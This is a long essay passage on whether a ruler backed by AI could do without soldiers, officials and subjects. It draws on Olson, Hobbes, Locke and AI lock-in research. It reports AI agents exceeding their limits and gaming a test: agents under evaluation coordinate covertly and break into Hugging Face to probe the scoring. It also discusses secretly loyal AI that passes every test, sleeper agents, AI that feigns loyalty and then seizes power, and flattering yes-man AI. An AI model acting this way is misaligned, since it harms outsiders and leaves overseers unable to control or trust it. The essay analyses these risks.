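No country is known to have an army that could hold its capital without soldiers, or a civil service that runs without officials. Forethought says the dangers it describes depend on AI much more advanced than anything that existed in April 2025. It reports a rough estimate that humanoid robots cost $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production, but adds that robots able to match people at every task would require significant technical progress.

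Automation has moved faster in office work. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its AI model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they need outside checking. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern". But Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks this system completed needed human intervention.

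If AI continues to automate desk work faster than physical work, it will replace analysts, clerks and programmers well before soldiers, electricians and miners. A ruler could then use AI to watch and administer a population, but he would still need people to make arrests. The East German government was in a similar position in 1989. It knew a great deal about its opponents, but it fell when it could not count on its forces to act against them.

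### AI that refuses

AI does not have to be obedient, and some developers want theirs to refuse orders that a good soldier would refuse. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026 to set out how it wants its models to behave, Anthropic observes that people who seized power illegitimately have always needed many others to help them. It asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and to refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose more broadly that developers design AI agents, especially those that do government work, to refuse to break the law, so that officials cannot use them as "AI henchmen".

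AI refusal could work better than human refusal in one respect. A soldier hesitates to refuse because he doesn't know whether his comrades will refuse too, but copies of one model tend to make the same decision. Suppose 1,000 people each have a 10 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order and decide independently. About 100 will refuse. If 1,000 copies of one model do the same job, there might instead be a 10 per cent chance that all of them refuse and a 90 per cent chance that none do. The average number of refusals is again 100, but the chance of stopping the order is very different.

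| Refusals needed to stop the order (invented example) | Chance with 1,000 people | Chance with 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Almost certain | 10% |
| 200 | Almost none | 10% |

People who decide independently are a better safeguard than copies of one AI model if a few refusals are enough to stop an order. If many are needed, the copies are better, because they all refuse or comply together. Real soldiers fall between these two cases because they watch and influence each other. With AI, the safeguard depends on how likely the model is to refuse. Developers can test that likelihood in advance and raise it towards 100 per cent, which no army can do with its recruits.

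Whoever trains the AI can also retrain it to almost never refuse, and one round of training changes every copy. A ruler who wanted to make human soldiers equally obedient would have to dismiss or terrorise large numbers of them, and they would have warning. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown by those with legitimate authority over it. If its own developers engage in extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping them and become passive, but even then it should not deceive them or sabotage their work. Anthropic has a good reason for this, since nobody can yet verify that an AI's values are sound, and an AI with bad values that fought off correction could be catastrophic. But the rule makes an AI's continued refusal depend on the people who control its training.

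Versions that don't refuse may also already exist. Anthropic says its constitution covers its general-purpose models but not some specialised ones. Forethought notes that employees of AI companies can use "helpful-only" models, which have few safety restrictions. A leader with access to such a model would not have to remove a model's refusals first.

The law is also an uncertain standard for AI to follow. In a constitutional crisis, different authorities disagree about what is legal, and Forethought does not think it is obvious what an AI should do then. A ruler who controls the legislature can also make his orders lawful before he gives them. Hobbes held that the sovereign's commands are the law, so an AI that followed the law in this sense would never refuse its sovereign. Locke's distinction between settled laws and arbitrary decrees would be more useful to AI designers, but someone would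 have to turn it into instructions that a machine could apply under pressure.

Forethought accepts that a determined leader could remove many of these safeguards but thinks they would still reduce the danger considerably. A government cannot change the terms on which a company supplies its AI unilaterally, and taking away other people's oversight gives them a reason to object. Many leaders may also be opportunists, who would seize power if it were within easy reach but would not spend years dismantling obstacles. This argument is persuasive for an elected president who still faces courts and rivals, but much less so for a sovereign of the kind Hobbes wanted, whom nobody has the authority to oppose.

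Retraining also takes people, at least for now. Engineers who declined to remove an AI's refusals would be doing what Xu Qinxian did, except that they are few and hard to replace. Anthropic's figure of 26 per cent matters because, if AI came to do nearly all the work of building AI, a company's chief executive could change an AI's loyalties without asking anyone else. Forethought fears that he could do so secretly, so that the AI passed every test and served him later. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models whose aims stay hidden until a chosen moment, although Forethought says that such deception is currently basic and easy to detect.

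Secret loyalties would threaten a ruler too. If his machines might obey the company that made them, he would have to worry about his suppliers as Roman emperors worried about their guards, who, according to La Boétie, killed more emperors than they saved. Insiders bring down most autocrats, and developers would then be insiders. As with other insiders, the developers' power over the ruler would protect them first, and would protect other people only if the developers cared about those people.

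### AI that disobeys for reasons of its own

The ruler's AI might also do things nobody told it to do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published that August, gives OpenAI's account. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought its main purpose was to find out how the test's scoring system worked.

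This is good evidence that a leading company could not keep its own AI within bounds in 2026. A sensible ruler would hesitate to stake his life on such systems, and as long as they behave this way, he has a reason to keep human soldiers and officials who can watch them.

An AI that exceeds its instructions is a poor substitute for a soldier who refuses to fire, because the soldier's refusal spares the person in front of him. OpenAI's agents went beyond their instructions and harmed an outsider, and a robot army with the same fault might attack people whom even the ruler wanted to leave alone. Nor does the ruler need perfect obedience all the time. Human armies have always had deserters and mutineers, and tyrants have stayed in power despite them. An AI-backed sovereign would need his machines to obey often enough to keep opponents afraid, and perfectly only on the few days when somebody tried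 to overthrow him.

The limit may not last, because companies lose money and customers when their AI ignores instructions, and they are working hard to prevent that. Forethought also warns that a leader might use AI that only pretended to be loyal. His coup might well succeed until the AI took power from him and ruled his subjects itself.

### Miners, engineers and repairers

As of late 2026, the strongest reason to doubt that a ruler could do without cooperation is that AI runs on chips, electricity and cooling systems that people make and maintain. Machines wear out, so he would need miners, truck drivers, power-station crews and the staff of a few extremely specialised chip factories, many of them in other countries.

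How much soldiers, officials and workers could restrain a ruler depends on how long he can manage without them. Suppose that he has 10,000 security robots, that 3 per cent of the working ones break down each month, and that he needs 5,000 to keep control. If everyone who makes and repairs them goes on strike, his force takes almost two years to fall below that number. Few strikers could go that long without wages, and he could use the remaining robots to force them back to work. A strike by power workers would take effect within hours, but a cautious ruler could protect himself with his own generators and fuel. People would have real leverage only if they supplied something he needs constantly and cannot store.

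They would also be few. A ruler who needs the whole population to work has to keep conditions bearable for most of it, while one who needs 50,000 technicians can pay them well, house them apart and watch them closely. Like La Boétie's six thousand, these technicians would have good reasons to support the tyrant and a share of what he took from everyone else. If they bargained with him, they would probably start with their own safety and pay. His need for them would do little to protect the rest of his subjects unless they were willing to take risks on those subjects' behalf.

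## A ruler who does not profit from his subjects' prosperity

A ruler whose subjects cannot stop him may still want them to do well. If he takes a share of what they produce, he gets richer as they do. Economists call this stake an encompassing interest, and they have used it to turn Hobbes's remark about a monarch's riches into a theory of why so many tyrannies were bearable. The theory assumes that rulers are selfish, so a selfish ruler is not a counterexample, but a ruler with another source of income might be.

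### Roving and stationary bandits

In the 1920s, warlords controlled much of China. They taxed people heavily and kept much of the money, yet most people under the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang apparently preferred him to the roaming bandits his army fought. The economist Mancur Olson wondered why anyone would prefer a thief who stays to one who soon leaves.

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) argues that roving bandits compete to take whatever they can find, so people stop producing. A bandit who can hold a territory and keep other thieves out does better by taking only part of the output each year, because people go on working if they can keep the rest. He also gains by preventing murder, which would leave him fewer people to tax, and by paying for public goods such as flood defences if they raise output enough.

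Olson thinks most governments of large populations began in this way, and says nobody has ever found a large society that obtained peace by a contract among its members. In a country of a million people, each person would bear the whole burden of what he did for peace and receive about a millionth of the benefit. This supports Hobbes's account of sovereignty by conquest over his account of sovereignty by agreement. Olson objects to calling such rulers predators, and compares them to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. The comparison is close to Locke's picture of the owner and his working animals, but Olson means it partly as praise.

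McGuire and Olson (1996) modeled the idea formally in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*. To take an invented example, suppose people produce 100 if the ruler takes nothing and 100(1 − *t*) if he taxes them at rate *t*. He then collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest when *t* is one half.

| Tax rate (invented example) | Output | Ruler takes | Subjects keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
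| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A passing bandit takes everything, and once people expect him, output collapses. The selfish ruler takes only half of the 50 his subjects produce, leaving them 25. Because he receives half of any extra output, he will spend 10 on a flood defence only if it adds at least 20 to what they produce. His self-interest therefore protects his subjects from ruin but leaves them much poorer than they could be.

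McGuire and Olson also prove that a ruling majority takes less for itself than an autocrat, because its members earn money in the market and lose some of it when taxes discourage work. In the invented example, a majority that earns a third of market income would set the tax at 25 per cent, and one that earns half or more would take nothing. If machines took over the work, this restraint would weaken, but the majority would at least spend the proceeds on most of the population.

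An autocrat's restraint depends on how long he expects to rule. If he is sure of ruling only for the coming year, he gains by seizing anything worth more than the tax it would yield in that year, and he behaves like a roving bandit again. Olson therefore thinks subjects have good reason to mean it when they say "long live the king". AI might help the Hobbesian side here, since a ruler whom nobody could overthrow could take a very long view.

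### Can a stationary bandit be worse than anarchy?

Even a ruler who lives off his subjects may leave them worse off than they would be without him. In *A Model of a Predatory State*, Moselle and Polak (2001) assume a primitive state whose rulers extort taxes for their own ends, and find that output and popular welfare can both be lower than under anarchy or organised banditry. The rulers in their model may protect people, as a social-contract government would, but they provide the public goods that raise revenue, which may not be the ones people need. Their ability to provide these goods can leave people worse off once they have adjusted taxes.

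For example, suppose a farmer grows 100 and the tax collector can carry off only 20 because the track is bad. The ruler then pays for a new road, which raises the harvest to 110 but also lets the collector take 50. The farmer now keeps 60 instead of 80, even though the road was useful.

Moselle and Polak also find that a corrupt state, which makes side deals with bandits, is especially bad. A long reign does not necessarily solve the problem. In an earlier version of the paper (1997), they let people form expectations about a long-lived king's taxes, and their conclusions were still pessimistic.

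Whether anarchy is worse than a selfish ruler depends on how much people lose to theft under it. Olson's roving bandits take nearly everything, but real bandits may be few, or people may hide their grain. If bandits take 20 per cent in the invented example, output is 80 and the producers keep 64, compared with the 25 that the selfish ruler leaves them. They would prefer him only if peace made them more than two and a half times as productive at any given tax rate.

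*The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State* (Konrad and Skaperdas, 2006) describes an anarchy in which each person chooses to be a peasant or a bandit, and each peasant divides his effort between farming and guarding his crop. People switch occupations until both yield the same income. In the simplest case, the share of his crop that a peasant keeps equals the share of his effort that he spends on guarding. Half the population then become bandits, the peasants spend half their effort on guarding, and output is only a quarter of what it could be. A ruler who ended the banditry could take a great deal and still leave people better off.

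But Konrad and Skaperdas think the most likely outcome is that several rulers fight over territory and spend on war everything that domestic peace has saved. People can then be worse off than they were without a state. The model also differs from Olson's in what limits the ruler's share. Konrad and Skaperdas argue that a promise of lower tribute is credible only if it reflects how much force each side could use. On that view, an AI-backed sovereign would take more than earlier rulers did, even if he still wanted his subjects' output, because the subjects would have less force to bargain with.

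### When machines supply the ruler's income

If the selfish ruler in the invented example also received 1,000 a year from automated mines, farms and factories, his total income would be 1,025. The 25 he still collects from his subjects would be about 2.4 per cent of it.

Wealth alone does not end a ruler's interest in his subjects. A greedy man with 1,000 still prefers 1,025, and he gets the most from his subjects by taxing them at one half. But they occupy land and use energy that he could now give to machines. If the machines would earn him more with those resources than the 25 he collects in tax, he gains by taking the resources from his subjects, even if he bears them no ill will. A king who lived on taxes could rarely gain this way, because land without people earned him very little.

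In the Highland Clearances of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, Scottish landowners evicted thousands of families because sheep farmers would pay higher rents. The landowners had a reason to want these families to prosper only as long as renting to them was the most profitable use of the land. Many of those evicted moved to the coast, to the cities or to Canada. They would have had nowhere else to go if one ruler had owned everything.

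A ruler's subjects may also be dangerous to him. Suppose that keeping them means a 3 per cent chance each year that they will overthrow him, and count only the loss of that year's income. If his only income is the 25 he collects from them, he loses 0.75 a year on average, so the risk is well worth taking. If he also has 1,000 from other sources, he loses about 31 on average, which is more than he collects from them. The richer he is from other sources, the more he risks by tolerating people who could remove him. If AI made rebellion impossible, he would no longer have this reason to get rid of his subjects, but they would also lose their means of defending themselves.

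Olson's theory already covers people who aren't worth keeping. He says hunter-gatherers had little reason to take slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to make guarding him worthwhile. Hunter-gatherers could leave other tribes alone, but a sovereign might not leave his unprofitable subjects alone if he wanted the land they lived on.

### States that live on oil

Governments funded by oil or minerals are the closest existing parallel to a ruler with his own income. They collect rent, the amount a resource sells for beyond the cost of extracting it, and need few of their own people to do so.

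Teodoro Obiang has ruled Equatorial Guinea since 1979. Offshore oil made it one of Africa's richest countries by average income, but about three quarters of its people were still in poverty in 2006, according to a household survey. Kuwait and Qatar also live on oil and gas, but their rulers give citizens free schooling, health care and well-paid government jobs. They have been much less generous to the foreign workers who make up most of the population. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it saves much of the money for later generations. So living on rent does not by itself make a government neglect its people.

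Political scientists disagree about whether oil makes dictatorship more likely. Michael Ross, in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested that oil money let their governments keep taxes low, buy support and pay for repression. But a country may depend on oil because its other industries are weak, and whatever weakened them may also have prevented democracy. To avoid this problem, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed individual countries over time, some from as early as 1800. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on resources.

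Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harm began only around the end of the 1970s. Until then foreign companies had kept much of the profit, and governments received far more of it after nationalising the industry. If Andersen and Ross are right, the harm depends on whether the ruler controls the money, and an AI-backed sovereign would control it by definition. But all three studies measure democracy, and a ruler can deny people the vote and still feed them well, as Kuwait shows. The studies therefore give little evidence about whether he would want them to prosper.

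The economist James Robinson argues in *When is a State Predatory?* (2001) that public investment makes a country richer but also strengthens people outside the ruling group, who can then compete for power. Rulers therefore tend to invest too little where holding power is very profitable, natural resources are plentiful and people have few skills.

The invented figures show why. Suppose a school system would bring the ruler 10 more in taxes after paying its costs, but would add one percentage point to his yearly chance of being overthrown. A ruler with an income of 25 would build the schools, because the added risk lowers his expected income by only about 0.35. A ruler with an income of 1,025 would not, because it lowers his by slightly more than 10. An earlier version of the paper, *When is a State Predatory?* (1999), finds that a ruler with a more encompassing interest and more concern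 for the future may be more likely to prey on his people. This contradicts Olson, who expected both to make a ruler gentler. Concern for the future can have the opposite effect because it also makes a ruler care more about staying in power.

Fear of revolt can also make rulers generous. In early 2011, as uprisings spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia's king announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. Kuwait's emir gave every citizen 1,000 dinars, about $3,500, and more than a year of free basic food, officially to celebrate national anniversaries. The timing suggests that oil-rich rulers spend partly to prevent unrest, so they are poor evidence of how an equally rich ruler would behave if he did not fear revolt.

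### Would a powerful AI have an encompassing interest?

*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, by the economist Henry Thompson (2026), applies Olson's reasoning to an AI that rules for itself. Thompson supposes that a superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and aims to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that people own. In the case closest to Olson's, the AI is too strong for people to punish and they have nowhere to flee. It can seize all the zinc at once, or tax people and leave them enough to make mining worthwhile.

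Let *S* be what the AI gets in the first year by seizing everything, *s* what it gets in each later year once people have little reason to mine, and *T* what it collects each year in tax. Let δ be the value it places now on a unit of zinc it will get next year, between 0 and 1. Thompson shows that the AI prefers to tax if

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*.

The right-hand side is what seizure gains in the first year, and the left-hand side is the discounted value of the output it destroys. With invented figures of 50 for *S*, 5 for *s* and 25 for *T*, the AI taxes people if δ is at least 25/45, or about 0.56. Thompson expects the AI to be patient enough, since software can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. He argues that even if the AI enslaved people, it would keep them healthy and educated as long as that made them more productive.

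Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take from people. They can protect themselves by refusing to produce more than they need to live unless the AI pays them in advance, because it can't steal what they have not yet made. He concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is impatient.

His list needs a fourth item, because in each of these cases the AI wants what people produce. Thompson defends this assumption with the theory of comparative advantage. Even if the AI could mine zinc better than people can, it might gain more by leaving the mining to them and spending its time on something harder. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that people's output is worth more than the resources that keep them alive. Horses could still pull carts after engines arrived, yet the US horse and mule population fell from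 more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because the animals' work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

A ruler who cares about the future has no reason to spare his subjects once their land and energy would yield him more without them. If they yield 25 a year and the same land and energy would yield 40 without them, removing them gains him 15 every year, and the more he cares about the future, the more that gain is worth to him.

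Thompson discusses a self-sufficient AI in his conclusion. It would have little reason to steal, but it might do great damage as a side effect, as a factory pollutes a river. He suggests that people could bribe it to stop, if making and enforcing the bargain were easy enough, and that they would try harder the more harm it did. But it is hard to see what they could offer an AI that needs nothing people make, since it would want only resources it could take anyway.

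A selfish human ruler is more dangerous than Thompson's AI in one respect, because he is mortal and may not care what happens after his death. He might restrain himself by promising fixed taxes, as Thompson thinks even a misaligned AI could do to encourage people to invest. But Olson had already argued that nobody can enforce an autocrat's promises. The economist Eric Rasmusen asks what would stop Leviathan from turning on citizens once they have disarmed, and he also finds that rulers have few ways to bind themselves. He proposes a progressive income tax, which takes a larger share as people earn more, so that the ruler profits from their prosperity, but this would do little for people whose earnings the ruler no longer noticed.

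### Kindness that costs almost nothing

A ruler may treat people well without profiting from it. Seth Herd, whose scenario of spreading AGI supports the Hobbesian side, is cautiously hopeful about a ruler with obedient superintelligence. Such a ruler could make everyone rich just by telling his AI to do it. He would need only slightly more goodwill than ill will, and Herd thinks most people have that.

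In the invented example, doubling what the subjects have costs 25, which would have taken the old ruler's whole income but takes only about 2.4 per cent of the new ruler's. The new ruler also has less reason to mistreat his subjects. Leopold's need for Congolese labour gave him a motive to force villagers to collect rubber and did very little for their prosperity. Unless he wanted the forest, a ruler with machines would have left the villagers alone.

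Rich countries' foreign aid gives a rough idea of how much a ruler with slight goodwill might give his subjects. In the early 2020s the main donor governments gave about a third of 1 per cent of their national income. At that rate, a ruler with 1,000 from machines would give his subjects about 3, which would not replace the 25 they used to live on. He would need about 7,600 to replace the 25 at the same rate. Herd's argument is therefore weak for a ruler who is merely rich, but much stronger for one with the enormous wealth that superintelligence might bring.

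Even then, the ruler may have other uses for the money. Olson observes that autocrats harm their subjects most through their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, which, unlike an appetite for food, has no natural limit. A ruler who wanted to fill the galaxy with monuments might begrudge any resources he spent on people.

Wealth that doesn't depend on a ruler's subjects also removes one reason not to persecute them. When Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in France in 1685, about 200,000 Huguenots left, and rival countries gained their skills. The prospect of such losses didn't stop Louis, but it gave rulers some reason for tolerance. A ruler with machines would lose nothing by expelling or starving a minority he disliked. If he is so rich that slight goodwill is enough to make most people comfortable, then slight dislike of a minority is also enough for him to destroy it. Herd's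 hope therefore requires a ruler with goodwill towards every group, which most rulers have not shown.

He also expects secure rulers to become kinder, which is a separate claim about character. But even if the ruler is kind today, his subjects' welfare depends entirely on his will, which makes his power arbitrary in Locke's sense. A ruler with an encompassing interest in his subjects' prosperity at least has a reason to treat them decently when he is angry or bored with them.

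People who live on a government's resource income are less exposed if they can vote. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the payment by about half, to roughly $1,000, and two years later Mike Dunleavy was elected governor after promising to restore it in full. An AI-backed sovereign might pay his subjects many times as much, but they could not vote for someone else if he halved the payment.

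## A ruler with no rival

Alaskans could punish the governor who cut their dividend because other politicians wanted his job. A ruler's rivals are the people who could take his office or his territory. Foreign rivals rule other states, while domestic rivals are the generals, ministers, heirs and party leaders in his own. The two kinds have restrained rulers in different ways, and a ruler may get rid of one and still face the other.

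### Foreign rivals

A ruler who may have to fight his neighbours needs healthy soldiers and people who can pay for the war. Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, and the next year the king of Prussia issued an edict to end serfdom, partly because his advisers thought free peasants would work and fight harder. Russia lost the Crimean War in 1856 and freed its serfs five years later. During the Boer War (1899–1902), British army doctors rejected so many volunteers that politicians began to worry about the health of the poor, and in 1906 Parliament let local councils feed hungry schoolchildren.

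Foreign danger can also make a ruler harsher. Peter the Great fought Sweden for 21 years, taxed Russian peasants heavily to pay for his army and tied them more closely to their lords. A ruler at war may not be able to wait the years it takes for healthier or freer subjects to strengthen the army.

Rivals also compete for reputation. In 1952 the US Justice Department told the Supreme Court that racial segregation was helping Communist propaganda abroad, and two years later the Court ruled against segregated schools. Occasionally a foreign army rescues a tyrant's subjects. In 1979 Vietnam drove the Khmer Rouge from power in Cambodia, and Tanzania drove Idi Amin out of Uganda. But both regimes had attacked the neighbour that removed them, and few of the autocrats in Svolik's data fell to foreign intervention, so a tyrant who didn't attack his neighbours could usually expect them not to intervene.

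If machines did the fighting and the work, rulers could compete without needing healthy subjects, and the competition might even hurt their people. A writer using the name cousin_it argued this in a 2026 debate with Seth Herd. Helping ordinary people uses up resources, so the rulers who care least about them would tend to win. Suppose two rulers start with the same number of machines, which would double each year if all their output went into building more. If one ruler uses 5 per cent of each year's growth to help his subjects and the other uses none, the first will have 78 per cent as many machines as his rival after ten years and less than half as many after 30.

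Herd expects such a contest to be short, because rulers cannot go on building weapons forever without using them or reaching a settlement. He adds that even 1 per cent of such a fast-growing economy would make people richer than they have ever been. That may be true, but only people who survived the contest would benefit.

### Domestic rivals

Domestic rivals are closer to the ruler and can act faster, which is why coups have removed so many autocrats. They help ordinary people mainly when they need followers. In 1215 English barons forced King John to accept Magna Carta, which mostly protected the barons but also promised that the king would not imprison any free man without a lawful judgment. In 1867 Britain's Conservatives went further than the Liberals had proposed and gave the vote to many working men in the towns, which roughly doubled the electorate. If AI supplied the force and the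 labour, a ruler's domestic rivals would have much less reason to seek ordinary people's support.

Fear of domestic rivals also made rulers cruel. When Mehmed III became Ottoman sultan in 1595, he had 19 of his brothers strangled so that none could claim the throne. Such fears had a basis. In *Killing Kings* (2011), the criminologist Manuel Eisner found that about 15 per cent of 1,513 European monarchs who reigned between 600 and 1800 were murdered.

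### What rivalry costs

The Second World War killed more than 60 million people. Perhaps 800,000 civilians died in the siege of Leningrad, most of them from hunger. Governments also use foreign enemies to justify repression at home. In 1937 and 1938 the Soviet secret police shot about 680,000 people, many of them Poles, Germans and members of other minorities whom Stalin suspected of working for foreign powers. Democracies have done this too, though with less killing. The United States interned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent during the war, most of them American citizens.

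A single world ruler would have no foreign enemies to fight or use as an excuse. AI could increase this benefit by making rivalry harder to manage. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 in a world where everything happens ten times as fast. The crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert thought that even a 24-hour limit on the actual deliberations would have led to a much riskier choice.

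### Neighbours and the end of totalitarian rule

The economist Bryan Caplan gives a different reason to want foreign rivals. In "The totalitarian threat", his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that the Soviet Union and Maoist China became milder because new leaders were no longer willing to sacrifice lives and wealth to maintain totalitarian rule. He rejects the explanation that their systems had stopped working, since Stalin and Mao were most secure while they were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

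Caplan thinks freer neighbours were probably the main reason for this change of heart. Their people were visibly richer and happier, and senior officials, who travelled and read foreign news, were the most likely to notice. Some of these officials stopped believing in the system, and eventually one of them came to power. A regime could try to prevent this by closing its borders, as North Korea and Communist Albania did. But then it could not copy foreign inventions and would fall behind, and after a few generations its neighbours would be strong enough to overthrow it at little risk.

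A world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have nothing better to compare it with, and it could stagnate without anyone overtaking it. Caplan thinks a world divided among a few totalitarian states, as in George Orwell's *1984*, would also be fairly stable. All of them would be poor, and each could use the others as enemies to keep its own people loyal. Rival states therefore do the most good when at least one of them is free.

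North Korea is a problem for this theory. It has had a rich democracy on its southern border since the late 1980s, and power has passed twice from father to son without major reform. Kim Jong Un reportedly went to school in Switzerland, so he had seen a freer country. A leader who learns that other people live better may conclude only that he must hide it from his subjects. Caplan expects isolation to fail in the end because stronger neighbours can easily remove an isolated regime, but North Korea's nuclear weapons make that much less likely.

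Caplan also estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within 1,000 years and last for at least another 1,000. His estimate was 0.1 per cent if the number of countries did not fall, and 25 per cent if it fell to one. These figures imply that he put the chance of a single world government at about one in five at most. He admits that the numbers are guesswork, so they are better evidence of how much he relied on rival countries as a safeguard than of the actual risk. In a post on Econlib (2008), he added that a totalitarian world order was probably more likely than most people think.

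Caplan did not expect AI to produce a ruler with no rival by conquest. Nick Bostrom had suggested that a country with a breakthrough in AI could subdue the rest of the world, but Caplan thought modern communications would spread the breakthrough before that could happen. So far he has been right, since several laboratories now have frontier AI. He would be wrong if one of them got far enough ahead to stop the others from catching up.

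### How AI could remove each ending

Past tyrannies ended when somebody conquered them, the ruler died and his successor wanted something else, the elite split, or the people revolted. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to prevent all of these endings. Institutions built on AGI could then pursue the same goals for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. This is lock-in, a state of affairs so stable that later people cannot change it.

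Their argument begins with preserving the ruler's goals. A dead king's wishes survive in documents and in the memories of people with wishes of their own. A digital mind, whether an AI or a detailed simulation of the ruler's brain, could survive unchanged, because computers can store many copies, compare them and repair any that have changed. Suppose each copy has a 1 per cent chance of corruption each year, the errors are independent, and the computers restore every copy to the majority version once a year. The goals are then lost only if more than half of the copies are corrupted in the same year.

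| Number of copies (invented example) | Average time until the goals are lost |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 years |
| 3 | about 3,400 years |
| 5 | about 100,000 years |
| 9 | about 80 million years |

AI could then carry out those goals. Old laws often fail because the people who wrote them did not foresee a new situation and are no longer around to explain what they meant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could restart a stored copy of the original mind and ask it. The institution could also replace any AI whose aims had drifted with an earlier version. No successor would bring different ideas, and if AI systems held the important offices, there would be no human elite to split into factions. Those systems could also watch for revolts and put them down. Caplan doubted that better surveillance would make totalitarian rule last much longer, because the main threat came from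 secret doubters inside the party, but an AI that had worked beside every official for years might find them too.

Of the ways the institution could end, they discuss war the least. They assume that most of the world's economic and military power stands behind the institution, which can then defend itself against whoever is left. So they explain how a ruler without rivals could stay in power, but not how he would get rid of his rivals.

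The argument has other weak points. It concerns what would be technically possible, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman do not claim that anyone is likely to do it. It also requires AI that pursues the goals people give it, and engineers cannot yet guarantee that for a single product, as OpenAI's runaway agents showed in July 2026. Copies protect a ruler only against errors that affect each copy separately. If all nine copies in the example share a design fault that has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of ruining them, the goals last no more than 10,000 years on average, however many more copies he makes. A restarted mind also knows nothing about the world it wakes up in, so somebody has to explain the new situation to it, and whoever does can influence its answer.

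Holden Karnofsky had used the idea of lock-in to argue that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in "most important century"*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he called his own discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". The later paper is far more thorough, but nobody can test a prediction about the next million years.

However, a tyranny does not have to last a million years to be worse than anarchy. In the earlier example of a mild tyranny and a severe anarchy, 1,000 years was enough. A ruler could also stay in power that long without locking in his goals. If medicine or a digital copy kept him alive, his rule might be permanent even though his policies changed whenever he changed his mind, and his subjects' welfare would depend on what kind of person he became.

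### Does secure power make a ruler better?

Herd is hopeful about this. He and cousin_it exchanged drafts for about a month, revised them about ten times, and still disagreed when they published their final statements. Both would prefer that nobody built such AI, or that it followed good values rather than one person's orders. They were debating which of two bad outcomes is worse. Half of Herd's case is his fear of spreading powerful AI widely, and the other half concerns character.

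Herd relies on most people having goodwill, and thinks they behave worst when they are frightened or competing. Every past ruler had something to fear. Kings risked torture and death for themselves and their families if they lost their thrones, so they struck first, much as the modest man does in Hobbes's state of nature. They were also ignorant, because their advisers lied to them. In 1959 a Soviet official in Ryazan promised Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production, and did it by slaughtering so many animals, including dairy cows, that output collapsed the following year. Herd argues that failures of this kind have killed far more people than malice has. He concludes that "secure power probably purifies," because a ruler with an obedient superintelligence and no rivals would be safe and well informed, and so would have the best possible conditions for becoming a better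 person.

Locke used the same verb in section 92, where he appealed to history against the idea that absolute power improves a man. Herd answers that no ruler in history has been secure. But then history can't support either side, because Herd has no example of a ruler whom security improved. Caplan says that Stalin and Mao faced no serious internal threat for decades, and they were among the worst rulers of all. Herd could reply that Stalin still felt threatened, as his purges suggest. If so, even perfect safety might not improve a ruler, because a suspicious man can stay afraid after the danger has passed.

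Herd uses "purifies" to mean that the ruler's beliefs and values would become more consistent as the ruler thought about them. Herd accepts that this would be very bad if those values were cruel to begin with. He guesses that 1 to 10 per cent of the people most likely to gain control of AGI would produce a truly horrible outcome. Sadists are rare, but people without much conscience are over-represented among the powerful.

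Cousin_it argues that rulers treat people worse as the gap in power grows, and that this gap matters more than the other details of their situation. His main example is Leopold's conduct in Belgium and the Congo. When Herd's side points out that a ruler with machines would not need to exploit anyone, he replies that the early United States did not need the Native Americans either. Even a well-meaning ruler might force his religion on everybody or try to "cure" gay people, and his subjects would have no recourse. Herd expects such a ruler to allow free speech because controlling what people think is obviously evil, but this has not been obvious to many sincere rulers.

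#### An adviser that flatters

Herd's hopes depend heavily on honest advice. His ruler hears critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and asks his AI whether they have a point. Cousin_it doubts that a ruler would accept an honest adviser. He says rulers have always wanted yes-men, and cites the US government's demand that Anthropic's AI not restrict it as a recent sign that they want yes-man AI too. In his view, a ruler surrounded by praise would come to see other people as less important and less real.

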